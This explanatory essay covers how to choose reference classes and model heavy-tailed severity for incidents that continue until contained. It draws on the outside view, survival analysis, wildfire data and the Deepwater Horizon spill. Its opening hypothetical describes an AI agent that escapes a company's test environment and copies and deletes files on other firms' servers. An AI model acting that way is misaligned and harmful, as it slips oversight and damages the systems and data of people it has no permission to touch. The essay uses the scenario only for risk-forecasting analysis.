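# Choosing reference classes for severity forecasts of AI incidents that continue until contained

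## Reference classes and harms with no fixed end

A severity forecast estimates how much harm one incident will do if it happens, measured in deaths, money or people affected. Forecasters usually start with a reference class, which is a set of earlier cases that resemble the new one. They look at how those cases turned out and adjust for what is different this time. For some AI incidents, the choice of reference class can affect the forecast more than anything the forecaster knows about the incident itself.

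In a hypothetical case, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using other software) escapes from a company's test environment on a Friday night. By Monday morning, investigators have found it on the servers of three other firms, where it is copying some files and deleting others. A forecaster has to estimate how much harm it will have done by the time it is contained.

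One forecaster compares an AI incident that continues until contained with a plane crash. A crash does nearly all its harm in a few seconds, the airline knows how many people were aboard, and the toll on the first evening is close to the toll a week later. So she adds up the losses at three firms, allows for a fourth that hasn't noticed its losses yet, and forecasts a total of $8 million.

Her colleague compares the incident with an epidemic, in which three cases on a Monday may be followed by many more. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and found a median toll of 76,000 deaths and a mean of 4.9 million. Because tolls in this class vary so widely, he has to allow for both thirty firms and three thousand. His average is many times higher than hers, mostly because of outcomes he thinks are unlikely.

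The two disagree about whether the harm is mostly over. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and more detail about the three firms wouldn't settle the disagreement.

### Severity and frequency

Frequency is how often a kind of incident happens, and severity is how bad a single incident is. Average frequency multiplied by average severity gives expected harm per year, which is useful for budgeting but helps little in understanding a single incident. For example, a hundred incidents a year at $1 million each and one incident a decade at $1 billion both come to $100 million a year.

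When asked how severe an incident could be, people often answer that such incidents almost never happen, which is a claim about frequency. Cirillo and Taleb criticize policy writing for a related habit, comparing deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. One fall from a ladder doesn't cause another, so last year's count is a good guide to next year's. The count of epidemic deaths is a poor guide because each infection can cause more infections.

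A severity forecast "given that it happens" also depends on what counts as happening. Cirillo and Taleb included only outbreaks with more than 1,000 estimated victims, which leaves out SARS, with between 774 and 916 deaths, and MERS, with 858 when they wrote. Their median of 76,000 therefore applies to outbreaks that had already grown large, and the colleague with epidemics in mind can't apply it directly to three firms. He needs either a class that includes the outbreaks that stayed small or a separate estimate of the chance that this incident passes the threshold.

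### Forecasting from past cases

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed the method in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US military's research agency. They separated two kinds of information a forecaster can have. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a novel's plot and its author. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels of that type sell. People rely on singular information and neglect distributional information, even when the singular information is scant. For example, builders finish on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Planners who consider each problem separately and find it unlikely underestimate the chance that at least one will occur. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy and proposed asking instead how long such projects usually take.

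*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example of Kahneman's own. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel thought it needed between 18 and 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He said that about 40 percent had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

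Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a three-step routine. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and places the new project within it. For the UK Department for Transport, he calculated from 172 completed road projects that planners should add 15 percent to a road budget for an even chance of staying within it, 32 percent for an 80 percent chance, and 45 percent for a 90 percent chance. The first recorded use was in October 2004, for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected to pay about £320 million, including allowances. Reviewers applied the rail figures to the same base cost and got £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks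 Projects* (2017) sets out the same steps for road building there and allows adjustments at the end.

Kahneman and Tversky had a rule for how far to adjust a reference class average using knowledge of the particular case. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. Given two manuscripts, the editor can tell which will sell better 80 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent, so they rescale the 80 percent to run from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), which gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The forecast then moves from the average toward the editor's estimate by 0.6 of the gap, to 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. An editor who does no better than chance should forecast 4,000 for every book of this type.

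In the first days of a new kind of AI incident, nobody has much of a record of telling severe incidents from mild ones. The skill score is then probably near zero, so the rule gives the hunch little weight and the forecast depends almost entirely on the class average, which makes the choice of class especially important.

Kahneman and Tversky said that their procedures had not yet been systematically evaluated. Flyvbjerg cites later experiments in favour of the method, which he calls the outside view, but the one he describes concerns students predicting their own grades. He also concedes that a method based on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky had already replied to that objection that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly calling many ordinary cases exceptional, which is not worthwhile in most situations. That seems right for book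 sales, but if an incident's worst outcomes are far more severe than the rest, false alarms may do less harm than missing one of those outcomes.

### The reference class problem

Choosing the class involves "both art and science", according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). For example, a driverless metro line under a river is a rail project, a tunnel and a big computer project. *Regression to the Tail* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, 2020) brings together figures showing average budget overruns of 45 percent for rail projects, 34 percent for large bridges and tunnels, and 107 percent for big computer projects. On a budget of £1 billion, the forecast is therefore £1.45 billion, £1.34 billion or £2.07 billion, depending on the class, even though all three averages are sound.

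Any event belongs to many classes, and the statistics differ from class to class. The rules of probability govern what to do with a probability once you have it, but they don't determine which class is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn wrote about it in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach in the twentieth.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that some version of the reference class problem affects every account of probability that gives real guidance about what to believe, not only those that define probability as frequency. He thinks part of the problem dissolves. The chance of a loss above $100 million *given that this is a data breach* and the chance *given that this is a self-spreading program* are different quantities, so they can differ without contradiction. But someone who has to act still needs to know which one to act on,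 and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. This may be of some help to an insurer with ten thousand policies, but it does little for someone forecasting the severity of a single unusual incident.

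Kahneman and Tversky suggested a practical way round some of this: compare a different quantity. Development projects in different technologies may be very hard to compare by cost but quite easy to compare by percentage overrun. The same approach should work for incidents. There are records of how long human intruders stay in a network before somebody removes them, though perhaps no past case resembles an AI agent loose on three firms' servers (some people hold that AI catastrophe has no reference class at all). A forecaster can take the duration from one class and the damage per day from another.

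### Accidents that finish and incidents that continue

A finite accident, such as a crash, does nearly all its harm when it happens, while a continuing incident keeps doing harm until someone or something stops it. Containment is the point at which new harm stops. It can come well before repair, as when a clamp stops the leak from a pipe that is still broken. The severity of a finite accident depends mostly on what was exposed to it, but the severity of a continuing incident also depends on how long people take to notice and stop it. The reference class for a continuing incident therefore has to consist of cases with similar responders as well as similar hazards.

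The disaster literature comes close to this distinction. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations disaster office, used an expert survey to help narrow a list of 302 hazards to 10 that could escalate globally, including deadly pandemics. These hazards share traits such as self-propagation, exponential growth and an ability to get past the established response. The briefing treats AI separately, as a process that could create or amplify other hazards. It also recommends looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that slow or halt a disaster's growth, which is close to what containment means here. These findings rest on expert judgement, including 254 survey responses. A forecaster can use them to decide what sort of past case to look for, but they don't supply a distribution of outcomes.

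Continuing incidents also make the data incomplete. Flyvbjerg's road figures come from completed projects, and the curriculum expert's seven to ten years covered only the teams that had finished. A list that includes only contained incidents has a similar but worse gap, because the incidents that run longest are the most likely to be still running when someone compiles the list. Statisticians call an incident that is still running censored, meaning that its final size is unknown. Cirillo and Taleb's list dates from April 2020 and includes COVID-19 as it stood that month, so anyone who read that entry as a final toll would have badly underestimated the pandemic.

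### Three meanings of "uncapped"

The word "uncapped" can mean several things, and a continuing incident can be uncapped in one sense but not in the others.

"No fixed end" can mean that nobody knows when the harm will end. Suppose a hospital's AI system misreads one type of scan and harms four patients a week until somebody spots the pattern. The harm has no set end date, but it isn't growing, and the hospital sees a limited number of patients.

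"No fixed end" can mean that the harm is growing. A program that copies itself across a closed network of 200 machines does more damage each hour than the hour before, until it runs out of machines.

It can also mean that the total has no practical limit. This is true of the cost of the Olympic Games, even though their opening date is fixed. When something goes wrong, the organisers can't delay the Games, so they can only add money, and the host has guaranteed in advance to cover the overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this the Blank Check Syndrome. They found overrun data for 19 Games between 1960 and 2016, and all 19 went over budget, Beijing 2008 by 2 percent and Montreal 1976 by 720 percent.

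Mixing these up leads forecasters to choose the wrong past cases. The hospital fault needs a class that shows how long such faults go unnoticed, and a forecaster who chooses epidemics because the harm is called "uncapped" will forecast far too high. If the harm is growing, a class of steady leaks will usually give too low a forecast. If the harm has no practical limit, it could exceed the largest past case.

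Harms with "no practical limit" can still have a limit. Some limits are natural, as when a disease has already reached everyone exposed to it. Others come from definitions, as when an insurance policy pays up to a set sum or a forecasting question counts only the harm before a certain date. A limit matters if it is low enough to affect the forecast. An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, which in 2020 meant 7.7 billion, while the deadliest in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed roughly 150 million. They point out that a limit so far above the observations has no visible effect on them. Fitting a curve to the data therefore won't reveal the limit, and the forecaster has to add it by reasoning.

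### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when a few very large cases make up much of the total. Here are two invented classes of ten past incidents, with losses in millions of dollars:

- Class A: 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12
- Class B: 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 25, 50

The ten losses in each class add up to 100, so both classes average 10. That average describes every incident in class A fairly well. In class B, the median is 2.5, most incidents are far below the average, and a single one accounts for half the total. Removing the largest incident lowers A's average only to 9.8, but it lowers B's to 5.6. Adding an eleventh incident twice the size of the old record would raise A's average only to 11.3. The large losses in B roughly double from one to the next, and nothing in the list suggests that they stop at 50. If the next one is 500, B's average rises to about 55, even though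 10 was the correct average of the first ten.

The usual model of a very heavy tail is the power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, so losses around $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion all contribute equally to the average, which never settles down however many cases one collects. The average is finite when α is above 1, but the variance (the usual measure of spread) is still infinite when α is below 2. Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimate that α is between about 1.2 and 1.7 for Olympic cost overruns, which have a mean of 172 percent and a median of 118 percent. Their sample of nineteen Games is small, and their tests couldn't distinguish a power law from the lognormal, another skewed distribution. For epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb's estimate works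 out at an α of roughly 0.6, which would mean the average is infinite.

Cirillo and Taleb used world population as the remote cap, which made the average finite again, at about 7 million deaths per epidemic. Simply averaging the list gives 4.9 million, so the plain average was too low even with 2,500 years of data.

Heavy tails also make the adjustment rule less reliable. Kahneman and Tversky adjust an intuitive estimate towards the class average, assuming that milder results tend to follow extreme ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say heavy-tailed classes show "regression to the tail" instead, meaning that a new case eventually exceeds the largest so far and raises the average. The 2014 Sochi Winter Games, for example, cost $21.9 billion, more than all earlier Winter Games combined. Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise prospective hosts to ask whether they could bear a 20 percent risk that costs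 at least triple. A severity forecast from a class like B can likewise give the chance of exceeding a stated loss, which is usually more stable than the average loss.

Ordinary variation in growth rate can produce a heavy tail, because modest differences compound into enormous differences in total harm by the time someone stops it. Taleb (2020) notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that an epidemic's death toll can have no defined average even though its growth rate has a thin-tailed distribution.

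## How time to containment sets the size of the harm

Differences in how long incidents run can also produce a heavy tail, even if every incident grows at the same rate. Two simple models relate containment time to total harm, one in which harm accumulates steadily and one in which it grows.

Both models assume that responders are equally likely to contain a running incident each day, however long it has already run. If the containment rate is λ, the chance that the incident is still running after *t* days is e^(−λ*t*), and the average containment time is 1/λ. With λ at one-third per day, containment takes three days on average. About 72 percent of incidents are still running after one day, 37 percent after three and 10 percent after a week.

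### Harm at a steady rate

Suppose an incident does harm at a constant rate *r*. If it runs for *T* days, the total harm *S* is *r* × *T*. The total exceeds some amount *s* only if the incident lasts longer than *s*/*r* days, so

P(*S* > *s*) = e^(−λ*s*/*r*)

The total harm from an incident follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *r*/λ. If an incident causes $1 million of losses a day, average containment times of one, three and seven days give average losses of $1 million, $3 million and $7 million. A forecaster who gets the average containment time wrong by a factor of two gets the average loss wrong by the same factor. Fewer than one incident in a hundred does more than five times the average harm.

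A hospital AI system that misreads scans and harms four patients a week will continue to do so until someone contains the fault. If such faults last ten weeks on average, the forecast is 40 patients harmed, and the forecaster's main job is to find out whether ten weeks is right.

### Harm that grows

Now let total harm start at *x*₀ and grow at rate *g*, so that it reaches *x*₀e^(*gt*) by day *t*. It takes ln(*s*/*x*₀)/*g* days to reach *s*, and the final total exceeds *s* only if the incident is still running at that point. Putting that number of days into the formula for containment gives

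P(*S* > *s*) = e^(−λ·ln(*s*/*x*₀)/*g*) = (*s*/*x*₀)^(−λ/*g*)

This is a power law whose exponent α is the containment rate divided by the growth rate. Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, gave this derivation and extended it to several kinds of random growth. They used it to explain why power laws appear in incomes, city sizes and the number of species in a plant genus. *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) traces the idea to work by Willis and Yule in 1922 on the geographical distribution of plants and animals.

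If λ is larger than *g*, the mean harm is *x*₀λ/(λ − *g*). Otherwise, α is at most 1 and the mean is infinite. Suppose harm doubles every two days and containment takes three days on average. An incident that is still running then has a 51 percent chance of lasting another two days, so each further doubling adds about as much to the mean as the one before. If containment takes seven days on average, the chance is 75 percent, and each doubling adds about one and a half times as much as the one before. If it takes one day, the chance is only 14 percent, and large losses add very little to the mean.

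The mean harm becomes infinite once the average containment time reaches 1.44 doubling times, which is 2.9 days in this example. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how fast responders work and how fast the harm grows, because a three-day response that is quick when damage doubles every month is slow when it doubles every day.

### Where the cap determines the average

No real loss is infinite, so the model needs a cap *K* at which the harm stops growing. With a cap, and with α standing for λ/*g* (and not exactly 1), the mean is

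*x*₀ × [(*K*/*x*₀)^(1−α) − α] / (1 − α)

The cap has little effect on the average when α is well above 1, because the term containing *K* is tiny. When α is below 1, that term grows with *K*, and the cap largely determines the average.

The table applies this to an invented incident whose harm starts at $1 million and doubles every two days. For comparison, the second column gives the steady case, at $1 million a day.

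| Average containment time | Steady harm: mean | Growing harm: median | Growing harm: mean, $1 billion cap | Growing harm: mean, $100 billion cap | Growing harm: mean, $1 trillion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1 million | $1.3 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 3 days | $3 million | $2.1 million | $8.9 million | $15 million | $19 million |
| 7 days | $7 million | $5.4 million | $98 million | $1.5 billion | $5.7 billion |

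With the $100 billion cap, increasing the time to containment from three days to seven multiplies the average loss by almost a hundred but raises the median only from $2.1 million to $5.4 million. Someone who judged the two classes by their typical incidents would think them quite similar.

When the average time to containment is seven days, most of the average harm comes from rare, long incidents. Harm takes 33 days to grow from $1 million to $100 billion, and fewer than one incident in a hundred runs that long. Those incidents contribute about $870 million of the $1.5 billion average. So a forecaster who quotes that average is mostly making a claim about how incidents behave in their fifth week, and may never have seen one last more than two weeks.

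The chance of exceeding a stated loss is easier to defend, because a cap above that loss doesn't affect it. The chance of a loss above $100 million is about 1.2 percent if containment takes three days on average and about 15 percent if it takes seven, whether the cap is $1 billion or $1 trillion. A cap set by an insurance contract or the wording of a forecasting question enters the formula the same way, and it's usually low enough to matter.

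In the growing model, harm doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the cap. A program that is running out of machines to infect would slow down well before then, so the model overstates how fast harm grows near the cap.

### Testing the model on wildfires

Wildfires are a good test of the growing model because they keep spreading until crews, rain or a lack of fuel stops them, and the records go back decades. The totals are as lopsided as the model would suggest. Strauss, Bednar and Mees (1989), in *Do one percent of the forest fires cause ninety-nine percent of the damage?*, found that the largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 80 to 96 percent of the area burned, depending on the region of the western United States. The California Fire Science Consortium's brief *Do 1% of Fires Cause 99% of the Acres Burned?* (2012) gives the regional figures: 80 percent between the Cascades and the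 Rockies, 94 percent in coastal Washington and Oregon, and 96 percent in northern California. Costs follow a similar pattern. Holmes, Huggett and Westerling (2008), in *Statistical analysis of large wildfires*, cite a finding that 1.4 percent of fires on US Forest Service land accounted for about 94 percent of firefighting spending there between 1980 and 2002.

Lopsided totals alone don't show that the model's mechanism is right. *Parametric models of the fire-size distribution* (Cumming 1999) provides a closer check, using lightning fires across 86,000 square kilometres of northeastern Alberta. The province records when lookouts detect each fire, when it goes out and how much it burned. (Extinction comes later than containment in the sense used here, because a fire can smoulder after it stops spreading.) Cumming found that the number of fires still burning fell over time as if each had a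 constant daily chance of going out, which matches the model's assumption about containment. For the 295 fires of at least 9 hectares between 1980 and 1998, a power law passed a standard test of fit. Its exponent works out at about 0.39, low enough that the average fire size would be infinite without a cap.

However, the fitted curve greatly overestimates how often the largest fires occur. About 15.5 fires in the size range the curve covers started each year, so it implies a fire larger than 428,000 hectares about every four years, yet the largest in the area since 1961 was about that size. It also implies a fire larger than the entire study area about every 14 years. Cumming concluded that the model needed an upper limit on fire size and found that standard methods couldn't estimate one from the data, though a resampling method gave a satisfactory figure. In *A parametric model of the fire-size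 distribution*, Cumming (2001) extended the work to records from 1961 and again found that the uncapped curve predicted too many large fires.

The way fires grow may be part of the problem. In Cumming's data, the size of a fire rose roughly as a power of its duration, which is slower than exponential growth. A fire front moving outward at a constant speed, for example, burns an area that grows with the square of time. If harm grows as a power of time and the chance of containment is constant, the total harm follows a Weibull distribution, which has a thinner tail than any power law and always has a finite average. If harm grows with the square of time, tripling the average containment time multiplies the average harm by nine. That is much worse than the steady case but far less than the hundredfold increase in the table. For an AI incident, it therefore matters whether every compromised machine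 can attack others or a single operator is working outward through a network.

Reed and McKelvey (2002), in *Power-law behaviour and parametric models for the size-distribution of forest fires*, used records from six regions of North America to test whether the model's central ratio, λ/*g*, is constant. For fires, this is the rate at which they go out divided by the rate at which they grow. A constant ratio would give a power law, but the ratio didn't appear to be constant in any of the data sets. A model with four parameters fitted best overall.

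The ratio can change during a fire for physical reasons. *Why only a few wildfires become extreme*, an article from the US atmospheric research consortium UCAR, describes research on the few percent of fires that burn nearly all the area. These fires need wind, terrain, dry vegetation and an ignition to coincide. The right conditions may last only a few days, so *g* can start high and fall close to zero within the week. In Canada's boreal forests, de Groot, Flannigan and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution described fire sizes better than a power law did.

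In a much larger data set, the best curve depended on the size of the fires and how they were grouped. Asadian, Zaerpour and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Extremes in Modeling the Size and Likelihood of Large Fires*, fitted three distributions to 30,331 large US fires from 1984 to 2024. The Weibull fitted ordinary fires worst, but it fitted the largest ones best when they grouped the fires into ten large administrative regions. In smaller ecological regions, the lognormal and a form of power law did about equally well on the largest fires. Curves fitted only to ordinary fires put the probability of extreme ones too high in some cases and too low in others, by up to a factor of a thousand. A forecaster with data on many small AI incidents and few large ones should expect the same problem.

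Asadian and colleagues also found that the largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 28 percent of the area burned, far below the 80 to 96 percent in the older study. Their data exclude fires below 1,000 acres in the west and 500 acres in the east. In a pure power law with a finite average, the largest 1 percent would account for the same share of the total whatever the minimum fire size, so the gap is further evidence against one power law for fires of every size. Some of the gap may reflect different regions and years.

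The most useful distinction for choosing a reference class is between fires that crews catch early and fires that escape them. Cumming left out the smallest fires partly because firefighting is most effective on very small fires, so their sizes depend on different processes from those that govern larger fires. An AI incident that has already escaped the first response belongs with other escaped incidents. If the class also includes the many incidents that somebody shut down within an hour, the average containment time will be too short.

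### Incidents still running when the list is made

The containment rate has to come from past incidents, and some of those may not be over. Take five invented ones:

- Responders contained three of them, after 2, 3 and 5 days.
- The other two are still running, after 6 and 14 days.

A forecaster who drops the two unfinished incidents gets an average containment time of (2 + 3 + 5)/3, or 3.3 days. This is too low because it leaves out the two incidents that have run longest. Counting those two as if they had ended today adds 20 days to the total and gives an average of 30/5, or 6 days. This is also too low, because both incidents will run past today.

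Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, uses the time that unfinished incidents have already run without being contained. The incident on its fourteenth day, for example, contributes fourteen days. If the containment rate λ is constant, its best estimate is the number of containments divided by the total time that all the incidents have run. Here that is 3 containments in 30 days, or 0.1 per day, which gives an average containment time of 10 days.

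If an incident does harm at a constant rate, correcting the time to containment from 3.3 days to 10 triples the forecast. For the growing incident in the table, with losses capped at $100 billion, the same correction raises the average loss from about $29 million to about $5.1 billion.

Only three incidents have ended, so the estimate of 10 days is rough. A conventional 95 percent interval for the average is about 4 to 48 days, and the severity forecast should reflect that range.

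It is also possible to do without the assumption of a constant rate. The Kaplan–Meier method works through the containments in order and asks what share of the incidents still running at each one ended there:

1. On day 2, one of five incidents ended, so 80 percent remained.
2. On day 3, one of the remaining four ended, leaving 80 × 3/4, or 60 percent.
3. On day 5, one of the remaining three ended, leaving 60 × 2/3, or 40 percent.

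The estimate then stays at 40 percent until day 14. A list of finished incidents alone would instead suggest that none lasts beyond day 5. Because the data run out on day 14, the method gives no estimate after that, which is a problem for a forecast whose average depends on week five.

Both methods assume that if an incident is unfinished on the day of the count, you learn nothing about how long it will run except that it has lasted until then. The assumption fails if, for example, companies stop reporting on incidents they have given up trying to contain. Neither method can account for incidents that nobody has noticed yet, because they aren't on the list. And if the list dates each incident from when somebody noticed it, every containment time on it is too short.

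Readers can't tell from the sizes of the incidents either whether some were still growing when they were recorded. Reed and Hughes showed that their power law appears whether a growing process ends at a random time or someone observes it at a random time. A list of incidents that are still growing can therefore have the same smooth, heavy-tailed size distribution as a list of finished ones.

### Time already elapsed

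Whether the fact that an incident has already lasted ten days should change the forecast of the time remaining depends on how the containment rate changes over time.

If the containment rate is constant and the forecaster knows it, the expected time remaining stays the same as the incident continues. With an average containment time of seven days, an incident still uncontained on day 10 has another seven days to go on average. The forecast of total harm still goes up, because the harm now grows from a higher starting point. In the doubling example, harm reaches $32 million by day 10, which raises the median final loss from $5.4 million at the start to $172 million.

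Forecasters rarely know the rate, though, and incidents differ in how hard they are to contain. Suppose nine in ten escaped agents are easy cases, which responders contain in an average of one day, and one in ten is a hard case, which takes an average of 20 days. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart at first. When an agent escapes, the expected containment time is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 days. After three days, responders would have contained nearly all the easy cases, so an agent that is still running has a 66 percent chance of being a hard one, and the expected time remaining is 13.5 days. After a week, it is close to 20. In this example, each day without containment is evidence that the incident is a hard case, so the forecast of the time remaining should lengthen.

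The expected time remaining until containment should sometimes shorten as an incident continues. If a software company is testing a patch and expects to release it on Thursday, an incident still running on Wednesday is probably near its end. The containment rate may also rise with time because responders learn as they go or bring in more people. *Zipf's law before the monetary economy and written administration* (2026), a study of ancient Japanese burial mounds, shows how such a rise affects the distribution of sizes. In its main model, growth stops at a constant rate, which produces a power law. If the stopping rate rises with time, fewer cases keep growing for very long, and the tail becomes thinner than a power law.

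The early response affects the tail less than the rate at which long-running incidents are contained. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) relaxes the assumption that growth has a constant chance of stopping at each step. The power law still holds if the chance of running past a given time eventually shrinks at a constant rate, and that late rate determines the exponent. In the example of the escaped agents, the 20-day rate of the hard cases determines the tail even though nine incidents in ten are easy. A forecaster concerned with very large losses therefore needs containment times from long-running incidents, which are the most likely to be missing from a list of finished incidents.

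### Regression to the tail

In *The law of regression to the tail*, Flyvbjerg (2020) took the idea he and his colleagues had used for Olympic budgets and applied it to pandemics, floods, wildfires, wars and cybercrime. He argued that these have no stable average to return to, because new record-breaking cases keep pulling the average up. If so, a historical average is the wrong basis for a forecast.

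New records by themselves are weak evidence of a fat tail, since a thin-tailed distribution with no upper limit also produces them. Flyvbjerg's test is how often new records occur and how far they exceed the old ones. In the growing model, half of the incidents that pass the old record exceed it by a factor of at least 2^(1/α), provided the cap is far away. That factor is about 1.3 for the class with a one-day average containment time and 5.4 for the class with a seven-day average. Adding a 30 percent margin to the worst case on file therefore leaves a planner reasonably safe in the first class but badly exposed in the second.

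A historical average from the seven-day class is also likely to be far too low. Suppose a forecaster averages ten finished incidents from this class, with the $100 billion cap. There is an even chance that the largest is below about $700 million, in which case the average is less than half the true figure of $1.5 billion. About 92 percent of such lists would contain no incident that reached the cap, even though those incidents make up most of the true average.

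One remedy is to fit a curve and use its average, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues did for Olympic cost overruns. A lognormal curve gave almost the same figure as the plain average of 172 percent, while two versions of the power law gave 259 and 746 percent. They couldn't rule out either kind of curve, so they reported the whole range. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) concludes that the tail is so heavy over part of its range that the average overrun "does not exist".

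A forest has a fixed area, which limits how large a wildfire can get. Flyvbjerg's claim that there will always be a worse event than the worst so far, which he applies to wildfires, therefore goes too far if taken literally. Cumming's uncapped curve failed because it predicted fires larger than the whole study area. With a cap, the distribution has a finite average, but a short list of past events will probably lack the rare cases that determine it.

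Flyvbjerg and colleagues still recommend reference classes for setting Olympic budgets, because they expect a forecast based on past overruns to be far more realistic than the 9.1 percent reserve in the bid for Beijing 2022. For a continuing incident, it is often better to take containment times and growth rates from the class and calculate the losses than to average past losses. If ten containment times average seven days, the true average is roughly five to nine days, allowing one standard error either way. In the doubling example with the $100 billion cap, the average loss could then still be anywhere from about $300 million to $3.7 billion, and the chance of a loss above $100 million could be anywhere from 7 to 23 percent.

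## The Deepwater Horizon oil spill

On April 20, 2010, the Macondo oil well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, about 50 miles off the coast of Louisiana. The explosion killed 11 people and sank the rig. Oil ran from the well for 87 days, until engineers closed it on July 15 with a capping stack, a device that fits over a wellhead and shuts off the flow.

A leaking well roughly fits the steady-rate model, in which total harm is the daily rate multiplied by the number of days. But in its environmental reviews of drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, the US regulator relied on a record of mostly short spills. The size it considered most likely for a large spill was about a thousandth of the size of the Deepwater Horizon spill.

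### The spills in the regulator's record

The Minerals Management Service, which then licensed offshore drilling, published two environmental reviews in April 2007 that covered the area of the well. Alexander (2011) traced the spill sizes in each in *The 2010 Oil Spill*, a report for the US Congress. In its review for the national five-year leasing plan, the agency assumed that the Gulf would have nine spills of at least 1,000 barrels over 40 years (a barrel is 42 US gallons). Four would come from pipelines (4,600 barrels each), four from platforms (1,500 each) and one from a tanker (5,300). These sizes were close to the averages of past spills of each type.

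In the second review, which covered 11 lease sales in the Gulf, the agency took 4,600 barrels as the most likely size of any spill above 1,000 barrels. It modelled how a slick of that size would evaporate and disperse but didn't model a larger one. Yet according to Alexander, the agency put the chance of a spill above 10,000 barrels at more than 99 percent over the 40 years in the same review.

The figure of 4,600 barrels suits a pipeline spill. Operators can usually detect a leak and shut the line, which limits the spill to the oil already in the pipe, according to the *Gulf of Mexico Catastrophic Spill Event Analysis* (2021) from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), one of the agencies that replaced the Minerals Management Service. Most pipeline spills are therefore close to finite accidents, with a natural cap on their size. An open well keeps flowing until somebody closes it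 or the reservoir's pressure runs down.

The agency based its conclusions on spills in US waters since 1964, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010), a White House review. Much larger spills had occurred even in those waters. A pipeline damaged by an anchor leaked 160,638 barrels over 13 days in 1967, and two blowouts in 1970 released 65,000 and 53,000 barrels. The agency's average for large pipeline spills was 4,600 barrels. That average could include the 1967 leak only if there were more than 40 such spills, so the agency probably averaged over later years.

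The most relevant case was Ixtoc I, a Mexican exploratory well that blew out in the Bay of Campeche in June 1979 and leaked for about 10 months. BOEM gives the total as 3.5 million barrels, about 760 times the size treated as most likely. In the lease-sale review, the agency discussed Ixtoc I when describing how oil affects turtles, birds and fish, but it left the spill out of its probability analysis because the spill happened outside US waters.

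That exclusion makes sense for estimating frequency, but much less sense for estimating severity. Adding a Mexican blowout to a count of US spills makes the rate too high unless all the Mexican wells that didn't blow out are counted too. But the amount of oil that escapes once a well is out of control doesn't depend on how many wells there are, and a maritime boundary has little effect on how long a well flows.

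There was also little data on deepwater drilling. The Council on Environmental Quality quotes a 2000 assessment in which the agency noted that no major blowout had occurred in the deep Gulf. Companies started 24,237 wells between 1971 and 1995, but only 901 were in water deeper than 1,000 feet. The agency put the blowout rate at about 7 per 1,000 wells and later found that 21 percent of blowouts spilled oil or drilling fluid. At those rates, 901 wells would produce about six blowouts and one or two spills of any size. The absence of a major spill was therefore weak evidence about how bad one could be.

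### Half a day or four months

The lease-sale review considered wells that get out of control. Alexander reports that most such incidents had lasted half a day, and that the agency therefore expected no significant effect on seawater quality. Half a day is a reasonable estimate for incidents in which the crew's first response works. At Macondo it had failed, so the well belonged with other blowouts that crews couldn't quickly control.

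The agency already had an estimate for that class. In the 2000 assessment, its staff considered a deepwater blowout that damaged the surface equipment too badly for crews to re-enter the well. Crews might then have to drill a relief well, which meets the original well underground so that they can plug it. The staff estimated that the effort could take 60 to 120 days and warned that few rigs might be available for such depths. Macondo's 87 days fall near the middle of that range.

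The agency also had flow rates on file. Ixtoc I had leaked between 10,000 and 30,000 barrels a day, and the higher rate over 60 to 120 days gives 1.8 to 3.6 million barrels. BP, which leased the Macondo site, had projected a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day in its exploration plan. Over the same period, that rate gives 9.7 to 19.4 million barrels. The official total of 4.9 million lies between the two ranges. These calculations are easy in hindsight, but they use only numbers that the agency had before the blowout. The Council on Environmental Quality found that BP's figure didn't appear in the agency's environmental reviews.

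### Why the flow estimates rose

A few days after the blowout, the Coast Guard first estimated that the well was leaking 1,000 barrels a day. Officials raised this to 5,000 on April 28. Alexander records that they eventually put the initial flow at 62,000 barrels a day, about sixty times the first estimate, declining to 53,000 by the time the well was capped.

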